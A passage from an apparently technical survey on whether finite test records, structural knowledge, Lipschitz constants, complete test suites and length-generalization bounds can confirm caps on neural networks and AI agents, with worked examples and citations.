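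*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) describes a language, also called Vehicle, that treats a network only as a function from inputs to outputs. To state a limit on an activation, a user could cut the network off after the relevant layer and submit the first part as a separate network. Vehicle gives an error message for formulas that alternate "there is" and "for all", so it rejects boundedness too. It can still contribute to proofs about runs of any length. In the main example, a network steers a car on a road 6 units wide, in a changing crosswind and with an imperfect sensor. A solver checks one property of a single steering decision, and a separate proof by induction shows that a car whose controller has that property never leaves the road.

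Boundedness is expressible in the Neural Network Logic that Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, presents. For a network N with one output, the formula is

there is a b such that for all x and y: if N(x) = y, then y ≤ b

Bollig proves that an algorithm can decide every formula of this logic if the networks use only ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero, or neurons that leave values unchanged. The algorithm uses the network's weights rather than test results. One network in his notes outputs the larger of two numbers. For that network, the formula is false if the inputs can be any real numbers, but true, with b = 1, if they must lie between 0 and 1. Bollig does not aim for an efficient algorithm, and he notes that networks used in practice can have millions of parameters.

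### Patterns and concepts

Other languages describe internal states by patterns. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) proposes activation patterns as an alternative to specifications that cover only inputs close to a known example. In its simplest form, a pattern records which neurons are on and which are off. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) defines "on" as any value above zero, so the pattern is the same whether a neuron's activation is 5 or 5 million.

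*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) also allows numerical thresholds. The tool learns rules of the form "if the activations at this layer satisfy these conditions, the output has this property", and can send them to a solver for proof. One rule for recognising the handwritten digit 5 has twelve conditions, such as one neuron staying at or below 1,237. On test images the rule was never wrong when it applied, but it applied to only 78% of the correctly recognised fives. The caps in such a rule are assumptions, so proving the rule shows what happens when the activations stay within them but doesn't establish whether they ever do.

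A specification about a concept such as deception also needs a map that assigns the concept a number for each input. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) presents Con_spec, a specification language for image classifiers. A user can write that whenever the classifier labels an image "truck", the concept "wheels" must be stronger in the image than the concept "ears". The formula has no meaning until the user supplies the map, called rep, which gives a number for each concept and image. The language's rules accept any map of the right type.

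A developer could use the same construction for a language model and write "deceptive is never stronger than honest", with two probes as the map. The formula would mean that one probe's score never exceeds the other's. If the developer replaced the probes, the same formula could become false of the same model. A map that returned 0 for everything would make the formula true of every model, including one that lies constantly. A valid proof of the formula therefore establishes nothing about deception unless there is separate evidence that the probes track it.

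Mangal and colleagues define "satisfies" relative to a chosen set of inputs, which can be all possible inputs or just a set of test images.

### The compactness theorem

If these languages are too weak, one alternative is first-order logic, the standard language of mathematics. Its formulas can apply "for all" and "there is" to individual objects, such as inputs, steps and numbers, but not to sets of objects. A theory is a finite or infinite set of first-order sentences, called its axioms. In logic, a model of a theory is any structure in which all the axioms are true, so a theory about agents may have many different agents as models.

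The compactness theorem states that if every finite part of a theory has a model, the whole theory has a model. Freund (2023), in *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic*, derives it from the completeness of formal proof. If a theory has no model, one can prove a contradiction from it. The proof uses only finitely many of the theory's axioms, so those axioms have no model either.

Let T be a theory that describes agents and their lists and includes the usual facts about the order of the numbers. Suppose that for every whole number n, T has a model in which q exceeds n on some input at some step.

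1. Add two new names to the language, a for an input and s for a step, and add infinitely many axioms: q(a, s) > 0, q(a, s) > 1, q(a, s) > 2, and so on.
2. Take any finite part of the enlarged theory. It contains only finitely many of the new axioms, so they mention a largest number n. By assumption, T has a model in which q exceeds n somewhere. If a and s name that input and step, every axiom in the finite part is true.
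3. Since every finite part has a model, so does the whole theory. In that model, the single value q(a, s) is larger than 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary whole number.

Logicians call such a value a non-standard number, and a model that contains one a non-standard model.

It follows that no first-order theory can describe all and only the agents with bounded lists if the bounds may be arbitrarily large. For every n, such a theory would have a model with a list longer than n. It would then also have a model with a single list longer than every n, and that model is not a bounded agent.

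Adding the axiom "there is a B such that q(x, t) ≤ B for all x and t" does not help. The axiom is a valid first-order sentence, but it can be true in a non-standard model where B is itself a non-standard number.

### When a theory does force a bound

The same argument also gives a converse. Suppose that in every model of T, every value of q is below some ordinary whole number. Then the enlarged theory in step 1 has no model, so by compactness some finite part of it has no model. Let N be the largest number in the new axioms that part contains. The axioms of T in that part then rule out q(a, s) > N. Since a and s do not appear in those axioms, they imply that q is at most N on every input at every step.

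If a first-order description guarantees that q is finite in every model, including nonstandard ones, then finitely many of its axioms imply one fixed cap on q. For example, suppose the axioms state that the list starts empty, that the agent opens at most 4 subtasks per step, and that the list is empty at least once in any eight consecutive steps. The list can then be non-empty for at most seven steps in a row, so q never exceeds 28. If the last axiom stated only that the list always becomes empty again at some later step, the axioms would not imply a cap.

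The theorem does not give N directly, but if a computer can list the axioms, it can list every proof from them and will eventually reach a proof of some cap.

### Models that no machine runs

The existence of non-standard models does not imply that testing must fail. If an agent opens one subtask at every step, its list has t entries at step t. In a non-standard model, the list can exceed every ordinary number because the step number can itself be non-standard. A machine that takes one step at a time reaches only steps 1, 2, 3 and so on, so it never reaches a non-standard step. The non-standard model therefore shows only that the axioms allow a list that no tester could encounter.

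The theorem still allows us to describe a particular bounded agent. If an agent's list never exceeds 9,000, the first-order sentence "q never exceeds 9,000" is true of it. But the theorem rules out a single theory that covers all bounded agents, whatever their bounds, and no unbounded ones.

The result also depends on the language. Bollig's formula expresses boundedness because he interprets it over one fixed structure, the real numbers, so b cannot be non-standard. PROMPT-LTL defines k as an ordinary whole number. Even plain LTL lacks the compactness property, as one set of formulas shows. The set contains "the list is non-empty at step 0", "the list is non-empty at step 1" and so on for every step, together with "the list is empty at some step". Any finite number of these formulas can be true in the same run, but no run satisfies them all, because every step in LTL is numbered with an ordinary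 whole number.

Being able to write a specification therefore does not guarantee being able to test it. Bollig's algorithm can decide boundedness for a ReLU network because it is given the weights, and a PROMPT-LTL checker works from a complete finite description of the system. A tester with only 3,000 records has neither the weights nor such a description. The proof that no finite record can settle whether a quantity is bounded does not need non-standard numbers, because both agents in it take ordinary steps and keep lists of ordinary length.

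## When can finitely many tests cover infinitely many inputs?

To confirm a limit over infinitely many inputs, testers need each run to be evidence about inputs they did not try. A record of runs alone never provides this, since an agent could match all 3,000 runs and still open subtasks forever on some other task. But testers sometimes know that inputs with the same beginning must give the same result, or that inputs close together must give similar results. One run then covers a whole set of inputs, and finitely many runs may cover them all.

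The relevant mathematical condition is compactness. A space is compact if every collection of open sets that covers it includes finitely many that still cover it. A set is open if, for each point in it, all sufficiently close points are in it too. Two infinite sequences of symbols are close if they share a long beginning, so the simplest open sets each consist of all sequences with a particular beginning.

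Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, treat a proposition as the set of cases in which it is true. This set is open exactly when a finite observation can verify the proposition in each of those cases. For sequences of 0s and 1s, "a 0 appears at some point" is open and "every digit is 0" is not. In a compact space, if every case has some finite observation that settles it, then a finite list of such observations is enough for all cases. The whole numbers, taken as separate points, are not compact. The sets {1}, {2}, {3} and so on cover them, but leaving out any one set leaves a number uncovered. (The compactness theorem of logic takes its name from the same idea.)

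### One deadline for every run

Suppose a system receives one symbol per step from a finite alphabet, and these symbols, including any that stand for random draws, completely determine the run. Suppose also that in every endless run, some finite beginning is enough to decide whether the run has a certain property. Then, although some runs may need more symbols than others, there is a single number N such that the first N symbols are enough in every run.

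The proof uses König's lemma, which Dénes Kőnig published in 1927. It states that a tree with infinitely many nodes, each with only finitely many branches, contains an infinite path. Here the nodes are the undecided beginnings, which can still be continued either to have the property or to lack it.

1. Suppose there is no such N. Then there are undecided beginnings of every length, so there are infinitely many of them.
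2. Sort them by their first symbol. The alphabet is finite, so at least one symbol starts infinitely many undecided beginnings. Choose it.
3. Sort the beginnings that start with that symbol by their second symbol, and again choose one that infinitely many of them share. Continue in the same way forever.
4. The chosen symbols form an endless run. Each of its beginnings has undecided extensions, so each is itself undecided, because once a beginning decides the property, no extension can reopen the matter.
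5. No finite beginning of this run decides the property, which contradicts the assumption.

This can establish that a quantity is bounded, which a finite record alone cannot do. Suppose an agent asks its user yes-or-no questions and always stops eventually, whatever the replies. By the argument above, some number N of replies is enough to end any run, so there are at most 2ᴺ different runs. Each run has a longest list of subtasks, and the largest of these finitely many lengths is a cap on the list's length in any run. The argument doesn't give a value for N, so the developer learns that a cap exists but not what it is.

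A cap of 50 on an agent that may run forever does not meet the condition, because no finite part of a run can confirm that the agent will always stay within the cap. Compactness helps with infinitely many inputs, but it does not make an endless run testable in finite time.

### When one step can carry any number

The proof fails if a single step of a run can contain an arbitrarily large number. Suppose an agent first reads the number of files in a project, k, and the event that decides the property comes at step k. Every run is decided after finitely many steps, but no fixed number N is enough for all runs, because a project may have N + 1 files. Step 2 of the proof fails because the undecided beginnings fall into infinitely many groups, one for each k, so every group can be finite even though there are infinitely many beginnings in total.

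Spelling out the number does not help. If the agent receives k as decimal digits followed by an end mark, the alphabet is finite again, but an endless string of digits is now a possible run. The agent waits forever on that run, so not every run is decided any more. The assumption has to hold for all endless sequences of symbols, including ones that no customer would send.

The proof works again if each reading has a known limit, which may differ from step to step. If the first reading is at most 1,000, the second at most 2,000 and so on, each step still has only finitely many choices, even though no single limit covers the whole run.

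### Searching an infinite set

If a suitable N exists, a tester can find it by testing. Suppose an agent stops at once if the user's first reply is "no", and otherwise asks exactly two more questions. The tester does not know this, but supplies replies one at a time and sees when the agent stops. The five possible runs are "no"; "yes, no, no"; "yes, no, yes"; "yes, yes, no"; and "yes, yes, yes". Half of all endless reply sequences begin with "no", and an eighth begin with each of the other four runs, so the five runs cover every sequence. If the longest list in any run has 31 subtasks, the tester has confirmed a cap of 50 and found that the true maximum is 31.

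The tester needed to know in advance that the agent is deterministic, so that nothing except the replies affects a run. Given that, completing the five runs proves that the agent always stops, so the tester did not need to know this beforehand.

Martín Escardó's *Infinite sets that admit fast exhaustive search* (2007) calls a set exhaustible if one program can determine, for any yes-or-no check that always gives an answer on the set, whether every member passes. The program may use the check as a black box. The Cantor space, the set of all endless sequences of 0s and 1s, is infinite but exhaustible.

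Ulrich Berger wrote a program of this kind in 1990, which Escardó explains in *Seemingly impossible functional programs* (2007), a post on the blog Mathematics and Computation. To find a sequence that fails a check, the program first works out whether any failing sequence starts with 0, by fixing the first digit at 0 and running the same search on the remaining digits. If one does, it writes down 0, and otherwise 1, then finds the next digit in the same way. This would go on forever if the check could depend on all the digits, but by compactness there is some n such that only the first n digits can matter. Fixing one digit leaves at most n − 1 that matter, and when none are left the search stops, because the check gives the same answer however the sequence continues. Finally, the program runs the check on the sequence it has built, and if that sequence passes, every sequence does.

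The computation required can be enormous or surprisingly small. On a 2007 laptop, the simplest version took about a minute to establish that "return digit 10" and "return digit 20" are different functions. Escardó's faster programs compared functions that look up digits at positions as far out as 6⁸⁰, a 63-digit number. Two such comparisons took less than three seconds together, whereas Berger's method would have needed at least 2 to the power 6⁸⁰ steps. The comparisons were feasible because only 12 digits were relevant, and 12 digits have 4,096 combinations. An agent whose behaviour depends on all of 300 yes-or-no replies has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ different runs, and no search order can reduce that number.

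The method places strict conditions on the set. Escardó shows that a set of whole numbers is exhaustible only if it is finite, but that sequences of whole numbers are exhaustible if a program can compute a limit on the number at each position. Escardó's longer paper, *Exhaustible sets in higher-type computation* (2008), proves that exhaustible sets of fully defined objects, such as endless sequences with no missing digits, are always compact. For such sets, compactness is therefore required for this kind of search, as well as helpful to it.

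The check must also give an answer on every sequence in the set, including sequences that no program could generate. Escardó notes that exhaustive search is no longer possible if the check is certain to finish only on sequences that programs can generate. The other sequences matter for testing because a human user's replies need not follow any program.

### A known Lipschitz constant

For inputs made of real numbers, such as sensor readings, a tester can use distance instead of shared beginnings. A Lipschitz constant for q is a number L such that moving the input by a distance d changes q by at most L times d. A test at one input then gives a limit on q at every nearby input.

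Suppose the inputs are the points of a square with sides of length 1, the specification is that q never exceeds 10, and someone has proved that L = 4. The tester divides the square into a 4 by 4 grid and runs one test at the centre of each cell. The largest of the 16 readings is 9.2.

Each cell has sides of 0.25, so its corners are 0.125 × √2, or about 0.177, from its centre. No input is further than that from a test. q can therefore rise by at most 4 × 0.177, or about 0.71, between a test and any input in its cell. So q is at most 9.91 everywhere in the square, which means the 16 tests have confirmed the cap for infinitely many inputs.

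A reading of r confirms the cap at all inputs within (10 − r)/4 of the test. This gives a disc of radius 0.2 for a reading of 9.2 and radius 1 for a reading of 6. A single test at the centre of the square with a reading of 6 would have been enough, since the corners are only 0.71 away. Higher readings can require many more tests. If the largest reading were 9.99, the discs could be as small as 0.0025 in radius, and a regular grid would need 283 cells per side, or 80,089 tests.

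The square, including its edges, is compact. So if q is continuous and stays below 10, the discs around some finite set of tests cover the square, even if L is unknown. But without L, the tester doesn't know how large the discs are and so cannot tell when to stop.

The number of tests grows very quickly with the number of input dimensions. A run of 50 steps with two sensor readings per step has 100 dimensions. In higher dimensions, the corners of a cell are further from its centre, so the grid needs more cells per side. The number of tests is the number of cells per side raised to the power of the number of dimensions, so both the base and the exponent increase. The table keeps L = 4, a cap of 10 and a largest reading of 9.2.

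| Input dimensions | Cells per side | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 125 |
| 10 | 8 | about 1.1 billion |
| 100 | 25 | about 10¹⁴⁰ |

The last case would be infeasible even with a better arrangement than a grid. In 100 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.2 has a volume of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹⁰, so if every reading is close to 9.2, any arrangement needs more than 10¹⁰⁹ tests to cover a cube of volume 1. Only much lower readings or a much smaller L would help.

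### Why L has to be proved

The covering argument needs an upper limit on L, but estimating L from pairs of tested inputs gives only a lower limit. For each pair, the difference in q divided by the distance between the inputs can be no larger than L, so L is at least as big as the largest of these ratios.

Suppose q is 9 everywhere in the square except within 0.1 of the centre, where it climbs steadily to 15. The centre is a corner shared by four cells and is 0.177 from the nearest test, so all 16 tests return 9. Every ratio between readings is therefore zero, and so is any estimate of L based on them. The true value of L is 60, and q exceeds the cap at the centre.

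As with the cap itself, tests can refute the claim that L is at most 4 but cannot confirm it, so a tester who estimates L has replaced one unconfirmed limit with another. White-box access lets the tester measure the slope of q at each tested input, but the slope at one point gives no information about a spike elsewhere.

A proof has to use how the system computes q. In a simple network, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and then applies a function that never increases distances, such as ReLU. Multiplying together the largest factors by which each layer's matrix can stretch a vector gives a valid L for the whole network. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with known constants, call this L overly pessimistic for ordinary trained networks. For example, if one layer triples the horizontal coordinate and the next triples the vertical one,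 the product is 9, although together they never stretch anything by more than 3. Finding the exact constant is NP-hard even for simple networks, so no known method is fast in all cases.

### Lipschitz constants in transformers

Self-attention poses a further difficulty in transformers, the networks behind current language models. An attention layer takes the vector representing each token (a word or piece of a word) and replaces it with a weighted average of the vectors in the text, usually after multiplying those vectors by a matrix. The weights come from dot products between the vectors, so the input affects both the weights and the vectors being averaged.

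*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that standard dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. For example, suppose the layer's learned coefficients are all 1 and its input is three single-number tokens, 0, −s and s. The token at 0 gives all three the same weight, so its output is their average, 0. If that token moves slightly towards s, the weights also shift towards s, and the output changes at a rate of 2s²/3 + 1/3. This rate is 67 when s is 10 and 6,667 when s is 100, so no single constant L is large enough for every s.

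Kim and colleagues also proposed a version of attention based on distances instead of dot products, which has a constant L for texts of a fixed length. They noted that ordinary attention has one too if the inputs stay within a compact set, but its value depends on how large the inputs can be. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this restriction matters little in practice, because the input space is finite. The space is finite for a model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum text length, but 50,000 possible tokens and a length of 1,000 give about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts, so a tester still needs a usable L.

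Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, derived explicit constants for compact sets. For the masked attention that text generators use, in which each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, one valid constant is

L = √3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖² R⁴ (n + 1) + n)

Here n is the number of tokens, R is the maximum length of a token's vector, and ‖A‖ and ‖V‖ are the largest factors by which two matrices made from the layer's weights can stretch a vector. If R, ‖A‖ and ‖V‖ are all 1, L is about 25 for 100 tokens and 245 for 10,000. If R is 10 instead, L is about 1,740 for 100 tokens.

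Most transformers limit R with normalisation layers, which rescale each vector before attention. But normalisation can magnify small changes. A standard form subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their spread. It turns (0.001, −0.001) into (1, −1) and (−0.001, 0.001) into (−1, 1), which magnifies the difference between them a thousandfold. As Brau and colleagues point out, this factor grows without limit as the spread approaches zero. Software can keep the factor finite by adding a small constant to the divisor, but the factor may still be very large.

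The formula also gives no single L for texts of every length. Castin and colleagues give another bound that does not depend on n, but it grows exponentially with ‖A‖R². Their measurements on two early language models, BERT and GPT-2, suggest that ‖A‖R² is at least about 100, which would make the bound at least about 2 × 10⁸⁹ times ‖V‖.

Their experiments also show that estimates from ordinary data can mislead. On extracts of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles, the measured constants of attention layers in BERT and an untrained GPT-2 grew roughly as the fourth root of n, but they grew as the square root on inputs built to be difficult. Going from 100 tokens to 10,000 multiplies the fourth root by about 3 and the square root by 10, so a tester who extrapolated from the ordinary texts would set L too low. Gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts an input to increase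 the constant, gave poor results, so the researchers had to construct the difficult inputs from their theory.

Another approach is to train a transformer so that its constant is known from the start. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) removed the normalisation layers, changed how attention scales its dot products and limited the weight matrices after every training step. A small model with a constant below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text. On internet text, a 145-million-parameter model with a constant of 10 reached 21.2%, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the proved constant rise to 10²⁶⁴.

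With that constant, a test with a reading 0.8 below the cap would cover only inputs within 8 × 10⁻²⁶⁵ of the tested input. The true constant may be far smaller. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the model's largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 for the ordinary model. But the 160 comes from a finite test, so it cannot replace the proved constant in a covering argument.

Networks without attention have done better. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained image classifiers with one to two billion parameters and a Lipschitz constant of 1. Their weight matrices are orthogonal, which means they preserve distances, so multiplying the layers' constants does not inflate the result. The classifiers leave out attention because it "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control". Even for such classifiers, researchers calculate a distance around each test image within which the predicted label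 cannot change, rather than trying to cover every possible image. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with guarantees at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks, an older design for images.

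## What knowledge of a system's structure makes a finite test suite complete?

The 16 tests on the square confirmed a cap only because someone had already proved that L was 4. Other proved facts can serve the same purpose, such as a limit on the number of states a program can have or on the degree of a formula. Such a fact rules out most of the systems that could have produced the test record. If every remaining system obeys the cap, the record and the fact together prove that the cap holds.

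*A Theory of Black-Box Tests* treats testing with knowledge of a system's structure as a kind of grey-box testing, and represents that knowledge as an assumption A, which is a set of systems. Tests can refute a requirement under A if every system in A that breaks the requirement can produce an observation that no system in A that meets it could produce. Tests can confirm the requirement under A if every system in A that meets it can produce an observation that no system in A that breaks it could produce. If the tester knows nothing, A must contain every system, including the chaos system, which could produce any observation. Once A excludes the chaos system, tests may be able to confirm a cap.

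Knowledge of a system may also let tests refute an obligation, as with the program that returns a wrong phone number. The tester must know both that the program is deterministic and that it answers every input, because a program that never answers breaks the requirement but produces nothing to observe. Torabi Dashti and Basin prove that refuting a requirement under an assumption always amounts to refuting some prohibition. For example, if a car must turn left or right at a crossroads, an obligation to turn right is a ban on turning left.

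A smaller set A of possible systems makes each test more informative, but the conclusion then holds for fewer systems. If the tested system is outside A, it can pass every test and the conclusion can still be false.

### A controller with 100 states

Suppose a program, the controller, adds subtasks to an agent's list and removes them. It is deterministic, receives no inputs while it runs and has at most m internal states. Its current state alone determines its next state and how much the list's length changes at that step, such as +3, 0 or −1. The tester sees only the length of the list.

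The first 2m changes then determine all later ones. To see why, consider two controllers of this kind that make the same first 2m changes. Their states can be combined into one set of at most 2m states.

1. Group the states by the next change they lead to. Then regroup them by their next two changes, their next three, and so on. Each round can only split groups.
2. If a round splits nothing, no later round does. States in the same group then have successors that also share a group, so looking one step further ahead cannot separate them.
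3. There can be at most 2m groups, so the splitting has stopped by round 2m.
4. The two starting states agree on their first 2m changes, so they are in the same group and agree on all later changes too.

With m = 100, the tester needs 200 steps. The controller has at most 100 states, so it must go through a start-up phase and then repeat a cycle, and the two together take at most 100 steps. The tester looks for a start-up phase and a cycle within that limit that reproduce the record. More than one pair may fit, but by the argument above they all predict the same future. If the changes in the list's length over a cycle add up to zero, the same lengths repeat forever, and the maximum is already in the record. If they add up to more than zero, the list grows without limit. They cannot add up to less than zero, because the list would eventually have fewer than zero items.

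For example, suppose the controller opens three subtasks at each of the first 10 steps, then one more every 40 steps, and closes none. After 200 steps the list has 34 items, but the tester can already conclude that it will reach 51 items at step 850 and that it has no maximum. This refutes the cap even though the record contains no violation. It also refutes boundedness, which no finite record can do by itself.

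White-box access removes the need to know m in advance. A tester who can read the controller's complete state only has to wait until a state recurs, which takes at most 100 steps.

The conclusion can fail if m is wrong. Suppose the controller has 251 states instead of 100, and it waits for 250 steps and then opens one subtask at every step. The first 200 readings are all zero, which fits a one-state controller that never does anything, but at step 301 the list has 51 items. Mistakes of this size are easy to make, since one overlooked byte of memory multiplies the number of possible states by 256. The true m would then be 25,600, and the tester would need 51,200 steps instead of 200.

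It can also fail if the length of the list influences the controller. Suppose the controller that opens a subtask every 40 steps also clears the list whenever its length reaches 40. Its first 200 steps are the same as before, so the tester predicts 51 items at step 850, but the list never goes above 40. A longer record can still establish that the list stays within a cap of 50. The system's future now depends on both the controller's state and the list's length, and only 100 × 51 = 5,100 combinations have a length of 50 or less. If the list stays within 50 for 5,100 steps, some combination has recurred and the system is in a loop, so the list will never exceed 50. No fixed number of steps is enough to determine whether the list is bounded at all, because the controller might clear a growing list only when it reaches a million items.

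### Complete test suites

Most controllers do receive inputs, so the tester must choose which input sequences to try. Software engineers often compare the implementation with a reference model, a finite-state machine that gives the correct output for every input in every state. They call the set of implementations they consider possible the fault domain, which corresponds to A. *Effective grey-box testing with partial FSM models* (2021) defines a test suite as complete if every correct implementation in the fault domain passes all the tests and every incorrect one fails at least one. *Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites* (2015) gives the usual version, m-completeness, in which the fault domain contains all machines with at most m states.

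M. P. Vasilevskii and T. S. Chow independently found a way to build such suites in the 1970s. Each test starts from the initial state and has three parts. The first is a sequence that leads to one of the reference model's n states. The second consists of up to k + 1 further inputs, where k is the number of extra states the implementation may have, so m = n + k. The third is a sequence from a set that distinguishes every pair of the reference model's states, used to check whether the implementation has reached the right state.

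According to *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024), the size of the suite is polynomial in the size of the reference model if k is fixed, but grows exponentially with k. The table gives the largest number of tests for a reference model with 10 states and 4 possible inputs, if 9 sequences are enough to tell its states apart.

| Extra states (k) | Tests |
|---|---|
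| 0 | 450 |
| 1 | 1,890 |
| 5 | 491,490 |
| 10 | about 503 million |

Ten extra states are not many. *New Fault Domains* points out that each additional yes-or-no variable in an implementation can double their number.

*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) proves that the suite is also complete for machines in which every state is at most k inputs away from a state that the first parts of the tests reach. With k = 5, such a machine could have up to 13,650 states instead of 15. But the tester now has to know that no state is farther away than that, and a program that misbehaves only after a particular 12-input code would break that assumption.

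If each output includes the length of the agent's list, a complete suite can confirm that the length never exceeds 50. The tester first checks that this limit holds in the reference model, which is possible because the model has finitely many states. Any implementation in the fault domain that passes the suite behaves exactly like the model, so its list never exceeds 50 either.

*Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* (2021) applies this method to programs that monitor a robot and intervene when it becomes dangerous. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can establish that the program has as many control states as the reference model and uses the same conditions for moving between them. Passing the tests then proves that the program is equivalent to the reference model. This is feasible for a small supervisor with an exact reference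 model, but a language model has no such reference model. For complex systems, *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (2021) warns that complete methods usually need very large test suites.

### Degrees, thresholds and cutoffs

Some structural facts limit how a quantity can depend on its input. For example, the values of a polynomial of degree at most d at any d + 1 points determine the whole polynomial. William Howden studied tests based on such algebraic facts in 1978. Suppose someone has proved from an agent's code that its peak number of subtasks is a polynomial of degree at most 2 in the number of files. If projects with 0, 1 and 2 files all have a peak of 31, the peak is 31 for projects of every size. If the peaks are instead 1, 3 and 7, the polynomial is n² + n + 1, and a project with 7 files will have a peak of 57. If the degree could be 3, three tests would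 not be enough, because 31 + n(n − 1)(n − 2) also equals 31 at 0, 1 and 2, but equals 55 at 4.

Bounded model checking limits time instead. A solver examines every run of a system, over all inputs, for up to k steps. *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024) calls k a completeness threshold if a property that holds for the first k steps of every run must hold forever. For a simple cap, k can be the system's diameter, the most steps that the shortest route from one state to another can take, because the system can reach every reachable state within that many steps. Finding the smallest threshold is in general as hard as checking the system with no limit on time.

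A threshold can apply to the size of data as well. *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety* (2023) describes a program for which checking arrays of size 2 is enough to rule out certain memory errors for arrays of every size. The program also handles a list, which had no threshold, so the guarantee for the whole program covered only lists up to the length checked.

A cutoff does the same for the number of components. It is a number c such that a system of c identical components has a property exactly when every larger system has it. Testing an agent that can start any number of identical sub-agents would require a result of this kind. According to *Reactive Synthesis* (2018), E. Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi proved cutoffs for rings of processes that pass a token around. For distributed protocols, *Automating and Mechanizing Cutoff-based Verification of Distributed Protocols* (2022)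 uses a solver to check that the system of c components can reproduce any violation possible in a larger one.

A cutoff guessed from tests can be wrong. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020) constructs a system in which a process can reach a certain state only if there are at least 16 processes, so tests with 1 to 15 processes would all pass. According to the same paper, every system of this kind has some cutoff for any given safety property, but for certain broadcast protocols it can be far too large to use.

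### Inputs of any length

Transformers raise a similar problem with length. Developers train and test a language model on texts up to some length, and users may then give it longer ones. Length generalization is the ability of a model trained on short inputs to handle longer ones correctly.

Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, ask how long the training inputs must be to guarantee that a learner is also correct on longer ones. They assume an ideal learner that sees the correct answer for every input up to length N and knows how complex the correct rule can be. N is long enough if any two rules of the permitted complexity that agree on all inputs up to length N also agree on all longer ones. A tester needs the same fact to conclude that a system matches a reference model on all inputs after testing only those up to length N.

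For finite-state machines that answer yes or no to a string of symbols, N is 2n − 2, where n is the number of states. With 100 states, N is 198, essentially the same as for the controller. But the controller had only one possible run, whereas there are about 8 × 10⁵⁹ strings of up to 198 zeros and ones. A tester could not try them all and would need a method like Vasilevskii and Chow's to select a few.

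A theorem that E. Mark Gold published in 1967 guarantees that a sufficient N exists for each rule in very broad classes, but doesn't give its value. Chen and colleagues prove that an algorithm can compute a sufficient N from the complexity of the rule exactly when an algorithm can decide whether any two rules are equivalent. An algorithm that can compute N can decide equivalence by comparing the two rules on every input up to that length. Conversely, an algorithm that can decide equivalence can go through the finitely many pairs of rules up to a given complexity, discard the equivalent pairs, and find the shortest input that separates each remaining pair. The length of the longest such input is a sufficient N.

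To apply this to transformers, researchers use C-RASP, a simple programming language whose programs count how often conditions have held so far in a text and compare the counts. Chen and colleagues found that for one-layer programs, N grows at most as the square of a limit on the constants in the program, and they also bounded N for some two-layer programs.

In general, though, two layers are enough to make N impossible to compute. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*. They encode equations as texts. For example, a text with two x's, three y's and five z's represents 2 + 3 = 5, and a program can check it by counting. Multiplication takes a more elaborate pattern. For any polynomial equation, they can write a two-layer program that accepts at least one text if and only if the equation has a solution in whole numbers. If an algorithm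 could compute N, it could run the program on every text up to length N and find out whether the equation has a solution. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can do this for every polynomial equation.

This result concerns idealised transformers that do not round numbers inside attention, so they can count over texts of any length. Yang and colleagues show that N is computable for transformers that round everything to a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does. But N grows exponentially with model size, and no better general bound is possible. For example, a one-layer transformer with p-bit numbers can detect whether a text contains at least 2ᵖ copies of a letter. On any shorter text, it behaves like a transformer that never detects anything. The difference first appears at 65,536 copies when p = 16 and at about 4.3 billion when p = 32.

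Bounds for simpler transformers are not much more practical. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) studies a one-layer version and requires only approximate agreement. Its bound includes the sixth power of the vocabulary size, which is about 1.6 × 10²⁸ for 50,000 tokens. The length actually needed may be much smaller, but a tester can't rely on that without proving it.

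### Two transformers that must agree everywhere

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, give an explicit length for transformers of any depth with fixed-precision numbers. If two of them produce the same outputs on every text of up to C tokens, they produce the same outputs on every text. C is the smaller of two numbers:

C₀ = r · (L₁D₁Fʰ⁺¹ + L₂D₂Fᵍ⁺¹) + 1

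C₁ = the number of ways to choose S items from rL + S

The two transformers have L₁ and L₂ layers, and L is the larger of these numbers. D₁ and D₂ are their widths, and h and g are how many numbers each of their attention heads handles per token. F is how many different values a number can take, and S is the size of the vocabulary. The number r depends on the arithmetic and is large enough that adding r copies of any positive value overflows to infinity.

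The overflow makes the theorem possible. An attention head can count earlier tokens of a given kind only up to r. The transformer can therefore use only a finite number of facts about the past, each of the form "this has happened at least so many times". Once such a fact becomes true, it stays true. A machine that tracks whether two transformers have disagreed can therefore change state at most C times.

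Suppose the shortest text that makes the transformers disagree has more than C tokens. Then at least one of those tokens does not change the machine's state. Deleting it leaves a shorter text that also makes the transformers disagree, which contradicts the assumption.

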